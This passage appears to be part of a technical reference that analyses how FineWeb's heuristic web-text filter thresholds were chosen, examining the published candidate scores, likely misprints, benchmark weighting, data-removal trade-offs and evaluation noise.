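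The FineWeb team chose a threshold of 0.12 from their real histogram because the low-quality version had a much higher density of pages below that value. They inspected what the rule removed and found many short lists and pages containing only layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up".

The paper and the web report describe the aim of step 4 differently. In the paper, the threshold cuts off sections of the histogram where the low-quality version is more frequent, while in the web report it makes the low-quality version resemble the high-quality one more closely. These aims can lead to different thresholds, and neither account gives a formula, so two people following the procedure on the same histograms may well choose differently.

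Using a different crawl for step 5 is a strength, because a rule that only picked up a quirk of the 2013 web would probably fail on pages from 2019.

### The sixteen candidates

The number of statistic-threshold pairs is 16 in the paper and 17 in the web report. The table below groups the 16 results from the paper's appendix by what the program counts. "Adopted" marks the three rules that went into FineWeb.

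| What the program counts | The page stays if the value is | Aggregate score | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | at least 0.12 (adopted) | 42.85 | 10.14% |
| | at least 0.12, or exactly 0 | 42.72 | 5.82% |
| | at least 0.08, or exactly 0 | 42.59 | 3.42% |
| Share of characters in duplicated lines | at most 0.01 (adopted; 0.1 in the main text) | 42.78 | 12.47% |
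| Share of lines shorter than 30 characters | at most 0.5 | 42.53 | 11.17% |
| | at most 0.67 (adopted) | 42.65 | 3.37% |
| | at most 0.69 | 42.58 | 3.73% |
| Share of lines with at most three words | at most 0.49 | 42.61 | 2.51% |
| Share of characters in duplicated runs of 5 to 10 words | at most 0.1, 0.084, 0.073, 0.065, 0.057 and 0.05 | 42.60 | 10.92% |
| Share of characters in the most frequent run of 2, 3 or 4 words | at most 0.13, 0.087 and 0.079 | 42.58 | 56.71% |
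| Mean words per line | at least 5 | 42.39 | 0.83% |
| | at least 7 | 42.56 | 2.32% |
| | at least 9 | 42.27 | 4.47% |
| Mean line length | at least 56 | 42.12 | 6.48% |
| Mean line length, "0.5 sampling" | at least 56 | 42.93 | 3.24% |
| | at least 40 | 42.03 | 1.50% |

The 16 candidates use only eight kinds of statistic, out of the fifty or more that the team computed. For three of the eight, the candidates are stricter versions of Gopher's repetition limits on duplicated lines, duplicated runs of words and the most frequent runs. The three limits on the most frequent runs fell from 20%, 18% and 16% to 13%, 8.7% and 7.9%. These stricter limits would have removed more than half of the pool, and their benchmark score was middling.

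The team adopted three rules, the best-scoring one each for punctuation, duplicated lines and short lines. These are also the three best kinds of statistic in the table, apart from the odd result for line length. Together the rules removed about 22% of the tokens. Their separate removal rates add up to about 26%, so some pages fail more than one rule.

With all three rules in place, the aggregate score rose by about 1%, which presumably means one percentage point. Together, the rules improved the score more than C4's terminal punctuation rule did while removing less text, and they raised FineWeb's score above C4's. If C4's rules remove 7% of 20 trillion tokens and the new ones remove 22% of the rest, about 14.5 trillion remain, which is consistent with the 15 trillion FineWeb had at release. FineWeb's Hugging Face dataset card now lists more than 18.5 trillion.

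The FineWeb team tested some thresholds more thoroughly than others. They tried three thresholds each for short lines and words per line. The one they adopted for short lines scored best, as did the middle one for words per line. For punctuation they tried 0.12 and 0.08 but nothing higher, so a threshold of 0.15 or 0.20 might have scored better. They report only one threshold for the duplicated-line rule. The runs are therefore decent evidence that these rules improve the score, but much weaker evidence that 0.12 or 0.01 is the best threshold.

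Apart from the line-length result, the scores run from 42.03 to 42.85, and chance may account for some of the differences. The table has no row for the pool with no added rule, so a reader can rank the candidates but can't tell how much any of them raised the score, or whether the weakest ones lowered it. Anyone who repeats the exercise should include that baseline in the table.

Penedo and colleagues are also unclear about which rules the baseline contained. They write that the baseline at each stage includes all the earlier steps, so it should already have had the C4 rules. But in the caption to their chart of the new rules, they call the baseline "base filtered", a term they use elsewhere for the blocklist, the English filter and Gopher's rules. If the baseline lacked the C4 rules, adding them might have produced part of the same gain. They couldn't have produced all of it, because the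 team later added each stage in turn in runs of 350 billion tokens, and the new rules still raised the score on top of the C4 rules.

### Mistakes in the published numbers

Three entries in the table need careful reading. The later *FineWeb Datasheet*, the supplement to the published conference paper, repeats all three, so it does not resolve the questions about them.

**Duplicated lines.** The paper's main text and the web report both give the threshold for the share of characters in duplicated lines as 0.1, but the paper's appendix table gives 0.01. In a 5,000-character article, one 60-character line that appears twice makes this share at least 0.012, so a threshold of 0.01 removes the article and a threshold of 0.1 keeps it.

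The averages in the web report support a threshold of 0.01. In the separately deduplicated versions of the two old crawls, characters in duplicated lines made up 0.0053 and 0.0058 of the text. If the average over all pages is 0.0058, at most 5.8% of pages can have a share of 0.1 or more, since otherwise those pages alone would push the average higher. Yet the rule removed 12.47% of the tokens. A threshold of 0.1 could only do that if the removed pages were more than twice as long as the average page, or if the 2019 crawl was much more repetitive than the older ones. With a threshold of 0.01, neither condition is needed. In favour of 0.1, the main text compares it with Gopher's 0.2 for the same property, and halving an older limit would be a natural choice.

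The FineWeb team released its processing library, datatrove, and says the script `examples/fineweb.py` reproduces the dataset. A developer who wants to copy the rule should take the threshold from that script and the default settings of the filters it calls, not from the paper.

**Short lines.** According to the main text, a threshold of 0.67 removed 3.73% of the tokens. The table gives 3.37% for 0.67 and 3.73% for 0.69. The table must be wrong, because any page with more than 69% short lines also has more than 67%, so a threshold of 0.69 can't remove more text than 0.67. Someone probably swapped the two removal rates in the table, and the main text is right. The table doesn't show whether the scores of 42.65 and 42.58 were also swapped, but they are so close that it would make little difference.

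**Line length.** The team did not adopt the rule with the highest score in the table (42.93), and they don't explain why. They also don't define its label, "0.5 sampling", but its removal rate is exactly half that of the plain rule with the same threshold (3.24% against 6.48%), so the program probably deleted each failing page with a probability of one half. It would be strange if deleting half of these pages gave the best score while deleting all of them gave almost the worst.

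The 42.93 is more likely a misprint, because the appendix sorts its results from best to worst but lists 42.93 near the bottom, between 42.27 and 42.12. Changing one digit would make it 42.13 or 42.23, either of which would fit there. If 42.93 is correct, the team passed over their best candidate.

A smaller discrepancy is in how the paper treats pages exactly at the punctuation threshold, such as a page with 3 punctuated lines out of 25. The rule in the main text removes these pages, while the rule in the table keeps them. The difference will affect few pages, but anyone implementing the filter has to choose one rule.

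### Repeating the procedure on another pool

A developer with a different pool first needs two versions of it that differ in quality. The FineWeb team got this difference by deduplicating an old crawl against many later ones, but that takes a lot of computation and a long series of crawls. Any two bodies of text from a similar source could be used instead, as long as proxy models trained on them get clearly different scores. It helps if the two are the same age and went through the same text extraction, since otherwise the histograms will partly reflect differences in age or extraction.

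Thresholds are also easier to compare if the developer spaces them by removal rate. Penedo and colleagues did this in FineWeb2 when they chose how confident a language classifier must be before a page counts as, say, Turkish. They set the candidate thresholds so that each step removed another 5% of the data, and trained a model at each. FineWeb did not space the thresholds for the eight statistics in its table this way. The three thresholds for short lines were 0.5, 0.67 and 0.69, and the last two are so close that they removed nearly the same text, so their runs were almost redundant.

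FineWeb's developers tested their filters on deduplicated text, but the datasheet for the released dataset lists deduplication after all the filters. Deduplication takes a lot of compute, so developers usually leave it until there is less text to process. For FineWeb2, the team deduplicated first so that no later step would change the effect measured in each filter test. A developer who tests in one order and produces the dataset in the other should measure the removal rates again.

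## Working out what the chosen threshold optimises

The FineWeb team picked their thresholds by aggregate score, which also depends on the size of the proxy model, the length of the training run, the choice of benchmarks and how the team averaged the results. Anyone who runs or judges such a test should write down the whole objective, because a threshold that is best under one objective can be poor under another.

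### The objective as a formula

The FineWeb procedure amounts to this:

Choose the t in T that maximises (1/K) × Σₖ aₖ(N, D, Fₜ(P)), subject to r(t) ≤ R

Here Fₜ(P) is what is left of the pool P after filtering with threshold t. The team trains a model of fixed size on a fixed number of tokens from each filtered pool. Of the thresholds they tried, they pick the one that gives the highest equally weighted mean accuracy, provided the filter doesn't remove too much.

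| Term | Meaning | FineWeb's value | How the team set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Candidates | 16 pairs of a statistic and a threshold | By eye, from histograms |
| P | Data pool | One 2019 crawl, after Gopher's rules and deduplication | To allow a comparison with C4 |
| N | Model size | 1.71 billion parameters | Computing budget |
| D | Training tokens | About 28 billion | Rule of thumb for a model of this size |
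| aₖ | Accuracy on benchmark k, averaged over two runs | Eight benchmarks | Early-signal criteria |
| 1/K | Weight of each benchmark | One eighth | Convention |
| r(t) | Removal rate | 0.83% to 56.71% | Measured |
| R | Highest acceptable removal rate | Not published | Judgement |

Only r(t) and the accuracies are measured. People chose everything else, mostly before the first run, and other choices could change which threshold is selected.

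Mohri and colleagues, for example, do not fix N and D. They define the value of a dataset as the lowest loss achievable by training on it, with any model size and any length of training. By this measure, they found unfiltered text best, even compared with text filtered by only Gopher's repetition rule or only its stop-word rule.

### How three teams chose their benchmarks

Penedo and colleagues wanted benchmarks for FineWeb that gave an early signal and whose scores varied little between samples of the same data. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues had already assembled a "small" set of six tasks with consistent results at small scale. They used it for internal comparisons and three other sets for comparisons with other people's models. Li and colleagues chose 22 of DataComp-LM's 53 tasks for its CORE set because those tasks give a low-variance signal even for small models. The EXTENDED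 set contains all 53.

| | FineWeb | RefinedWeb "small" | DataComp-LM CORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 6 | 22 |
| In all three | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA, ARC | the same | the same, with HellaSwag and ARC counted twice |
| Other tasks | CommonSense QA, OpenBook QA, SIQA, MMLU | BoolQ, SciQ | Reading comprehension, quiz questions, word prediction, symbol puzzles, a law-exam task and others |
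| Score | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy, rescaled for guessing |

Half of FineWeb's tasks and two thirds of RefinedWeb's come from the same four benchmarks. This overlap is unsurprising, because the three teams wanted much the same thing from a benchmark, but it makes agreement between their results weaker evidence than it looks.

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues measured steady improvement as the rank correlation between training step and score, which is 1 if the score rises at every checkpoint. To estimate noise, they trained four models on unfiltered Common Crawl with different seeds. They also measured how consistently a benchmark ranks the models from one checkpoint to the next. This consistency matters most for choosing between datasets, but they found no reliable cut-off for it and did not use it to select tasks.

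Many teams don't measure any of this. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new training method, says that developers usually inherit their benchmark suites by convention. Its developers compared ways of drawing a suite from 44 candidate tests and measured how far apart each suite spread the models' average scores. The spread was 1.82 for their own suite, which they picked with measured signal in mind, 1.69 on average for random suites, and 1.56 for a suite of the most frequently reported benchmarks. The popular benchmarks therefore separated the models less well than random suites did on average, though they make it easier to compare results with published ones.

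### What early-signal benchmarks leave out

If every small model scores at chance on a benchmark, including it adds only the same constant and some noise to every candidate filter's score, so leaving it out makes the measurement less noisy. But leaving it out also gives the ability it tests zero weight. A filter could then delete all the text from which a larger model would have learned that ability without lowering its score.

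Whether small models appear to have an ability can also depend on how the test is marked. On MMLU, which offers four options per question, Li and colleagues' models with about a billion parameters scored around 25%, the level of chance, when marked by comparing the probabilities they gave to the options' letters. When Li and colleagues used a different program, which compares the probabilities of the full answers, some models of that size scored above chance. FineWeb's developers used this second program, which is why their suite includes MMLU. However, the full-answer method may be poor at separating larger models. Three well-known models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 43% and 44% with it, but between 56% and 62% with the letter method.

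FineWeb's eight benchmarks have a lot in common. The questions are short and in English, and each comes with a list of possible answers. The model never has to write anything. The suite therefore does not test whether a model can:

- write a program,
- work through a calculation,
- follow an argument across a long document,
- hold a conversation,
- write a poem or a letter,
- use any language other than English.

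CORE is broader and includes tasks in which the model must find an answer in a passage or complete a sequence of brackets. EXTENDED adds school mathematics with written working, medical questions and tests for social bias, but none of its 53 tasks requires the model to write a working program or a page of prose.

Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated only on academic benchmarks, using models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and that a setup closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. They also warn that their filters have probably left little code in FineWeb, and advise users to add code from elsewhere. Adding data from elsewhere is reasonable for code, which has large datasets of its own, but it works less well for recipes or forum threads, which come mainly from the web.

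### Equal weights are still weights

FineWeb's aggregate score averages eight benchmarks, five of which test common sense. A rule that added one point to each of these five and took one point from each of the other three would raise the average by 0.25 points, which is more than most of the gaps between neighbouring candidates in FineWeb's table. The rule would look like an improvement, but a developer who wanted a model for answering science questions should reject it.

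FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selects for educational value, scored from 0 to 5. Hugging Face reports that thresholds above 3 improved results on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but clearly lowered those on HellaSwag and PIQA, so the team chose 3 as the best compromise. The same runs could have favoured a stricter threshold if the team had given more weight to the knowledge benchmarks.

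Rescaling changes the weights too. DataComp-LM converts an accuracy a on a task with chance level c into (a − c) / (1 − c), so one extra point of accuracy counts as 2 points on a two-option task and 1.33 points on a four-option task. Each answer also moves the average more when a task has fewer questions. One CORE task has only 32 questions, so one more right answer raises its accuracy by 3.1 points and the CORE average by about 0.14. One more right answer among HellaSwag's 10,042 questions raises the average by about 0.001, even if it counts in both of HellaSwag's entries.

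A long list of benchmarks may also measure fewer things than it seems. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the scores of 4,576 models on a public leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. It calculated an "effective dimensionality", (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where each σ² is the variation among models along one independent direction. Six unrelated benchmarks with equal variation would give 6, and six perfectly correlated ones would give 1. The leaderboard's value was 1.7. Two of its benchmarks had a correlation of 0.96, so the average in effect counted one ability twice. Weighting the benchmarks at random changed the top-ranked model 38% of the time.

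Few developers could justify one exact set of weights, so it is useful to recompute the average with several reasonable sets, which requires no new training. If the preferred threshold changes, the result depends on the weights, and the developer should choose them deliberately.

### What a deleted token costs

Each run in FineWeb's filter tests used about 28 billion tokens, regardless of how much text the filter kept. The crawl held around 200 billion tokens, so a filter could delete 86% of it and still leave enough for a run without repeating any text. DataComp-LM's starting pools are about 57 times as large as its training runs, so a filter can delete 98% of a pool and still leave enough.

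The test therefore doesn't penalise a filter for deleting text. It compares a filter that keeps the best 20% of a pool with one that keeps 95% as if both left the same amount of text, even though the first leaves less than a quarter as much. The objective needs the limit R because this difference matters to a developer who plans to train on all the remaining text.

RefinedWeb's developers stated a target size of 3 to 6 trillion tokens, enough to train models with 40 to 200 billion parameters. When they applied their own filters and deduplication to C4, the result scored 56.4%, slightly above RefinedWeb's 56.2%. But they judged that using both sets of rules would remove too much text to reach their target, and suggested the combination for shorter training runs instead.

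FineWeb's developers set no such figure. They rejected C4's terminal punctuation rule, which removed about 30% of the data, and accepted their own three rules, which together removed about 22%. Their limit was presumably between the two, or depended on how much each rule improved benchmark scores.

The results for the punctuation rule show how much text the filter must remove to gain extra benchmark points. Two of the three versions of the rule exempt pages where no line ends in punctuation.

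| Version of the rule | Aggregate score | Tokens removed | Points gained per extra 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.08, pages at exactly 0 kept | 42.59 | 3.42% | – |
| Threshold 0.12, pages at exactly 0 kept | 42.72 | 5.82% | 0.054 |
| Threshold 0.12, no exception (adopted) | 42.85 | 10.14% | 0.030 |

Each step down the table gains 0.13 points, but the last one removes an extra 4.3% of the tokens, nearly twice as much as the step before. If that rate held for all 20 trillion tokens of deduplicated text, the last step would remove about 860 billion extra tokens, or five times the size of C4.

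The 0.13-point gain is small. If every benchmark had 1,000 questions, it would be about ten more right answers out of 8,000, which chance could easily produce. Oddly, the exception would also keep the navigation menu from the invented examples at the start of this reference, which has no punctuated lines, but not the recipe, which has two.

A developer can make the trade explicit by putting a price on text. Instead of setting a limit R, choose the threshold that maximises

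mean accuracy − λ × r(t)

where λ is the number of benchmark points that 1% of the pool is worth. Among these three versions, the adopted rule wins only if λ is below about 0.030. Between 0.030 and 0.054, the middle version wins, and above that the mildest one does. Someone who has far more text than they can train on could reasonably set λ near zero. Someone who is already repeating data should set it higher.

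Some candidate thresholds are poor choices regardless of how much keeping text matters, because another threshold scores higher and removes less. For example, FineWeb's limit of 0.5 on the share of short lines removed about three times as much text as the limit of 0.67 and scored lower. Excluding such candidates makes it easier to choose among the rest.

The builders of a public dataset can't know every user's λ. Hugging Face dealt with this by releasing two versions of FineWeb-Edu, one with 1.3 trillion tokens at threshold 3 and one with 5.4 trillion at threshold 2. The same approach would work for heuristic filters, and so would publishing the measurement for each page, as RedPajama-V2's developers did.

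### Goodhart's law in filtering experiments

Developers use benchmark accuracy as a proxy for a model's general usefulness, which is harder to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Several filtering experiments have produced results consistent with this, all using classifier filters.

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) describes an early test of filter strictness. Gao used a classifier like the one behind GPT-3's training data, which scored pages by their resemblance to pages that Reddit users had linked to. He filtered Common Crawl at six levels of strictness, discarding between 41% and 93% of it, and made a 40-gigabyte training set from each result. He then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and averaged its accuracy over 13 equally weighted tasks. Accuracy rose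 at first as the filter became stricter, then fell, and on almost every task the strictest filter was not the best.

Gao suggested that the classifier score was a mixture of real quality and irrelevant resemblance, so a strict cut-off increasingly selected for the resemblance. On its own, that would usually shrink the gains rather than turn them into losses. A further experiment by Gao suggests that the filter was also removing whole kinds of writing, including some that the tasks needed. The share of each training set that resembled books held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of the crawl, then dropped sharply. Text that resembled medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

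In this experiment the classifier score failed as a proxy for quality, and the benchmarks exposed the failure. For heuristic thresholds, this result is mainly a reason to run the benchmark tests. The share of punctuated lines is also only a proxy for quality, and tightening that rule without checking the results could do the same kind of damage. In FineWeb's results for mean words per line, the middle threshold scored best, which is a similar pattern on a small scale, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

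Benchmarks can fail as a proxy too. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selected web pages for their similarity to the practice questions of ten common benchmarks, including all four that the suites above share. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared the result with DCLM-Baseline's classifier filter:

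| Selection method | Ten targeted benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the 39 other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points over DCLM-Baseline but lowered scores on the rest by 2.1 points. A developer who looked only at the ten would have chosen the data that did worst on the rest. Targeting the broad set of 39 worked well on both groups.

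In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise text from small trusted collections, kept the highest-scoring part of a web corpus, and trained models with 350 million parameters on it. Accuracy on a science benchmark generally improved as they kept less of the corpus. But for most of the collections, the loss on the trusted text fell at first and then rose. With two of them, the strictest filters left the model worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. The benchmark gain did not come from training data that was more like the trusted text.

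This is because such a classifier gives its highest scores to pages that are likely in the trusted collection and unlikely in the ordinary web corpus. Strict filtering therefore favours the most distinctive part of the trusted collection over the part that resembles ordinary web pages. The distinctive part happened to be closer to the benchmark.

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter standard for clean data. A model trained on the clean text should predict the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text does. Lightly scrambled text passed this test against heavily scrambled text in most of their comparisons, but the classifier's selections did not show this pattern. A developer could apply the same test to a heuristic filter by measuring both proxy models' loss on a held-out sample of the unfiltered pool. A filter that fails this demanding test may still be useful, but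 passing would be good evidence that the filter had removed mostly junk.

### How far this applies to a few coarse rules

A classifier filter can respond to thousands of features of a page, and developers often use it to discard 90% of a pool. A heuristic filter uses one count and usually cuts off one end of its range. FineWeb's three new rules together removed 22%, well below the levels at which Gao saw accuracy fall. Nait Saada and colleagues also conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale rather than by finding a small perfect subset, and coarse rules are suited to that kind of removal.

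Like the classifiers, the FineWeb procedure compares a better collection with a worse one, but it compares one property at a time to find candidate thresholds. It can therefore go wrong in the same way, by treating an irrelevant difference as a sign of quality.

Choosing only a few thresholds also leaves little room for overfitting. FineWeb's final three rules came from a set of 16, so the benchmark results could be used to choose among at most 560 combinations. It would be very hard to tune a model to particular test questions by moving a punctuation threshold, whereas the method Mizrahi and colleagues used compares pages with more than 14,000 benchmark questions.

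FineWeb's developers also deserve credit for publishing most of their objective. They released their evaluation setup and the models from their tests, so a critic can recompute the average with different weights or run a new benchmark on those models without training anything. Developers who previously set thresholds by inspection also had an objective, but they didn't write it down.

FineWeb's developers thought human ratings of the models' answers would probably be the most reliable measure, but too slow and expensive. In their web report, they call their small-model test a "reasonable proxy" and advise others to use a diverse set of tasks and avoid overfitting to any single benchmark, but they chose which C4 rules to adopt by looking at HellaSwag alone. Selecting data for HellaSwag alone can leave a model weak on other tasks. When Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages only for similarity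 to HellaSwag, their model scored 61.5% on HellaSwag and 28.7% on MMLU. Selecting for all ten benchmarks gave 59.9% and 48.9%. C4's rules are far too crude to have an effect of that size, and FineWeb's developers later confirmed in longer runs that these rules also raised the aggregate score.

Defenders of benchmark averages also argue that broad suites track general ability. Sha and Zhao's leaderboard data give some support for this, since a single direction accounts for 76% of the variation among models. But those models differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to be better at everything. In a threshold test every model is the same size, so the correlation that size produces is absent. Across all 4,576 models, scores on a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of about 0.5. In a selected group of 188 models it was −0.64, and Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal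 to model size. With a correlation that negative, no positively weighted average of the two scores can have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

DataComp-LM offers a closer comparison, because its models differ only in their data and training settings. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline under five settings. CORE and EXTENDED ranked the three datasets in the same order under four of them. In the fifth, which had the smallest gap on CORE, RedPajama led C4 by 0.7 points on CORE but trailed it by 0.1 on EXTENDED. The agreement is partly due to overlap, since EXTENDED contains all the CORE tasks. These results suggest that a large win on a narrow suite usually holds on a broader one, but most differences between neighbouring thresholds are much smaller than 0.7 points.

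These arguments are mostly about overfitting, and they address it fairly well, but they are less reassuring about the loss of content the benchmark doesn't test. A developer who compares only two punctuation thresholds has almost no chance to overfit, but could still remove nearly every recipe from the pool without changing the score.

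## Telling a real gain from noise

FineWeb's 16 candidate filters scored between 42.03 and 42.93, a range of 0.90 points. Before ranking them, a developer needs to know how far apart 16 equally good filters would have scored by chance. Penedo and colleagues published each candidate's average score, which is enough for a rough estimate. Scores from the individual runs would have allowed a much better estimate.

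### Noise from training and noise from questions

Part of the noise comes from the training run, through the seed and the random sample of pages. The usual measure of this scatter is the standard deviation. When results follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within two. Let sₖ be the standard deviation of a single run's accuracy on benchmark k. If luck on one benchmark is independent of luck on the others, the average of m runs over K benchmarks has a standard deviation of

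σ = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_K²) / (K√m)

FineWeb tested each candidate on eight benchmarks in each of two runs, so the final score averages 16 results. If the noise in each result is independent and has the same size s, then σ = s/4, and one point of noise per benchmark becomes 0.25 points in the final score. If a seed raised scores on all the benchmarks at once, σ would be larger.

The rest comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark's 1,000 questions are a sample of all the similar questions someone could have written. For a model with accuracy a on n questions, the standard deviation from this source, called the standard error, is

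√(a(1 − a) / n)

The standard error of a 42.5% accuracy score on 1,000 questions is 1.6 percentage points. Averaging eight such benchmarks reduces it to 0.55 points. If two models answered separate sets of questions, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.78 points, which is larger than nearly every gap in FineWeb's table.

But all 16 candidates answered the same questions. If those questions happen to be hard, every score drops and the ranking stays much the same. The comparison then depends only on questions where the two models disagree. If only model A is right on a share b of the questions and only model B on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

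√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If b and c are both 8%, the error is 1.3 points on one benchmark and 0.45 points over eight, instead of 0.78. Part of this error is training noise, because two models trained on the same text with different seeds also disagree on some questions. Adding the paired error to σ would count that part twice.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. Paired analysis requires each model's result on every question, not just its total. Developers who don't want to write the code can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library for these comparisons.

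### What sixteen equally good filters would look like

Sixteen independent draws from the same bell curve have an expected range of about 3.53 standard deviations. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 points per averaged result (0.90 / 3.53) would therefore typically produce the whole 0.90-point spread, even if the filters were equally good. The 16 published scores have a standard deviation close to that, 0.24, which would not change if the suspicious 42.93 were a misprint for 42.13.

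The calculation assumes that the noise is independent across results, equally large in each, and roughly bell-shaped. If the team used the same two seeds for every candidate, some of the noise may have moved all 16 scores up or down together. Shared noise doesn't widen the range, so the 0.25 would describe only the noise that differs between candidates, and the total noise in each score would be larger.

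The mildest filters offer a rough check on how much of the spread in scores is noise. Eight of the candidates removed less than 4% of the tokens, so their training pools were almost identical to the pool without any new rule and should have similar scores. Yet the standard deviation of their scores is 0.26, as large as for the whole table. Removing 3% of a pool can have a real effect if the removed text is bad enough, but the effect probably wouldn't differ this much across eight filters.

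Eight of the 16 scores lie in the middle of the table, between 42.53 and 42.65, but noise of 0.25 points would put only about three there. The noise may be smaller than 0.25, with a few filters really better or worse than the rest, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

The team could have settled it from runs it had already paid for. With two runs per candidate, the gap between the runs, d, measures the noise directly, and J candidates give a pooled estimate for a single run:

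s = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_J²) / 2J)

With 16 candidates, this estimate would typically be within about 18% of the true value, whether or not the filters differ in quality. Published threshold tests should include both scores for each candidate.

### Measured noise in similar models

Other teams have measured the noise by repeating runs. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 versions of pretraining data. At the largest size, about 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, they used three seeds for each version. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points for some versions of the data. Their ten benchmarks include all eight of FineWeb's.

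Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to measure noise with less compute. They trained 20 models of about 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting values and ten with different data orders, using 23,000 GPU-hours. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run, so a developer can identify noisy benchmarks without training extra models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation between late checkpoints was 0.5% of the score on HellaSwag, 3.0% on OpenBook QA and 0.6% on an average of nine benchmarks. For an average score of 42.5, that 0.6% is about 0.26 points.

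Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting values. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.41 on PIQA, 0.55 on SIQA and 0.80 on the harder part of ARC. These figures are for full-length benchmarks, and the full HellaSwag has ten times as many questions as FineWeb's version. If training noise affects each question independently, it is larger on shorter benchmarks. With 1,000 questions each, these four benchmarks and MMLU would have a typical noise of about 0.74 points.

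Two papers from 2026 measured noise in an overall score. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of the same 3-billion-parameter setup, a standard deviation of 0.25. *ReScraper* compares two methods of cleaning web text, with five seeds each at 400 million parameters, and reports standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.36 points.

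The last column shows the noise each result implies for the average of two runs. Where the source gives noise per benchmark, that average also covers eight benchmarks.

| Source | What varied | Noise in one run | Implied σ for a FineWeb score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | Seed and data order | Up to 2 points per benchmark | Up to 0.50 |
| Heineman and colleagues | Late checkpoints of one run | 0.6% of a nine-benchmark average | 0.18 |
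| Madaan and colleagues | Starting values | 0.74 points per benchmark, adjusted for length | 0.19 |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | Starting values and data order | 0.25 points overall | 0.18 |
| *ReScraper* | Seed | 0.36 to 0.39 points overall | 0.26 |

None of these setups matches FineWeb's exactly, because the model sizes, training lengths and benchmarks in the overall scores differ. Several of the experiments also changed less between runs than FineWeb did, whose two runs differed in both seed and data sample. The 0.50 is a worst case, because the 2 points apply only to some versions of the data. A σ of 0.2 to 0.25 seems a reasonable working figure and is close to what would explain FineWeb's whole spread.

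Fixing the order of the data may not reduce the noise much. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes tests with eight seeds on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy still varied substantially when only the initial weights changed, though it was relatively stable on HellaSwag.

Either question noise or training noise can be larger. In the models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the seed noise on HellaSwag was less than half the standard error from the questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found the opposite in fine-tuning a finished model, where training noise was roughly twice the sampling error on a 1,000-question test. An error bar computed only from the number of questions would have been much too narrow in that case.

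### Which of FineWeb's gains are credible

With a σ of 0.25, the difference between two candidates has a standard deviation of 0.35, so a gap needs to be about 0.7 points to be significant at the 95% level. Of the 120 pairs among the 16 candidates, five differ by more than 0.7 points, while chance alone would produce about six such pairs.

The score differences between neighbouring thresholds are far below that level. The exception for pages with no punctuated lines changed the punctuation rule's score by only 0.13 points. The three thresholds for short lines all scored within 0.12 points of each other, so these runs cannot show that a limit of 0.67 gives better scores than 0.5 or 0.69.

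More runs would help, but small differences are expensive to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of d points at the 95% level, a developer needs about

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

runs per version, where s is the noise in a single run's aggregate score. A σ of 0.25 for two runs means an s of about 0.35. The table assumes roughly 310 GPU-hours per run and that the developer already knows s.

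| True gain | Runs per version | GPU-hours for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 2 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 points | 8 | 5,000 |
| 0.26 points | 29 | 18,000 |
| 0.13 points | 116 | 72,000 |

Testing whether the exception in the punctuation rule lowers the score by 0.13 points would take nearly as much computing as all of FineWeb's experiments combined. The team used two runs per version, which is about right for detecting a gain of one point.

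The team reported a gain of about one point when it applied its three adopted rules together. At this noise level, one point is 2.8 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be luck. The combined test also required new models trained on differently filtered text, so its result wasn't simply the sum of the lucky scores that had led the team to choose each rule. The 350-billion-token runs by Penedo and colleagues confirmed the gain. There is good evidence that the three rules help as a group, but much weaker evidence for each rule separately, and the runs provide almost none for the exact thresholds.

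ReScraper's comparison is an example of a clear gain. Its average score over five seeds was 1.23 points higher than the competing method's, and its worst run beat that method's best. The gain is more than five times the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.24 points.

### The line-length pair

The oddest pair of results in FineWeb's table comes from the filter that requires an average line length of at least 56 characters. The filter scored 42.12, while its "0.5 sampling" variant, which apparently deleted only half of the failing pages, scored 42.93.

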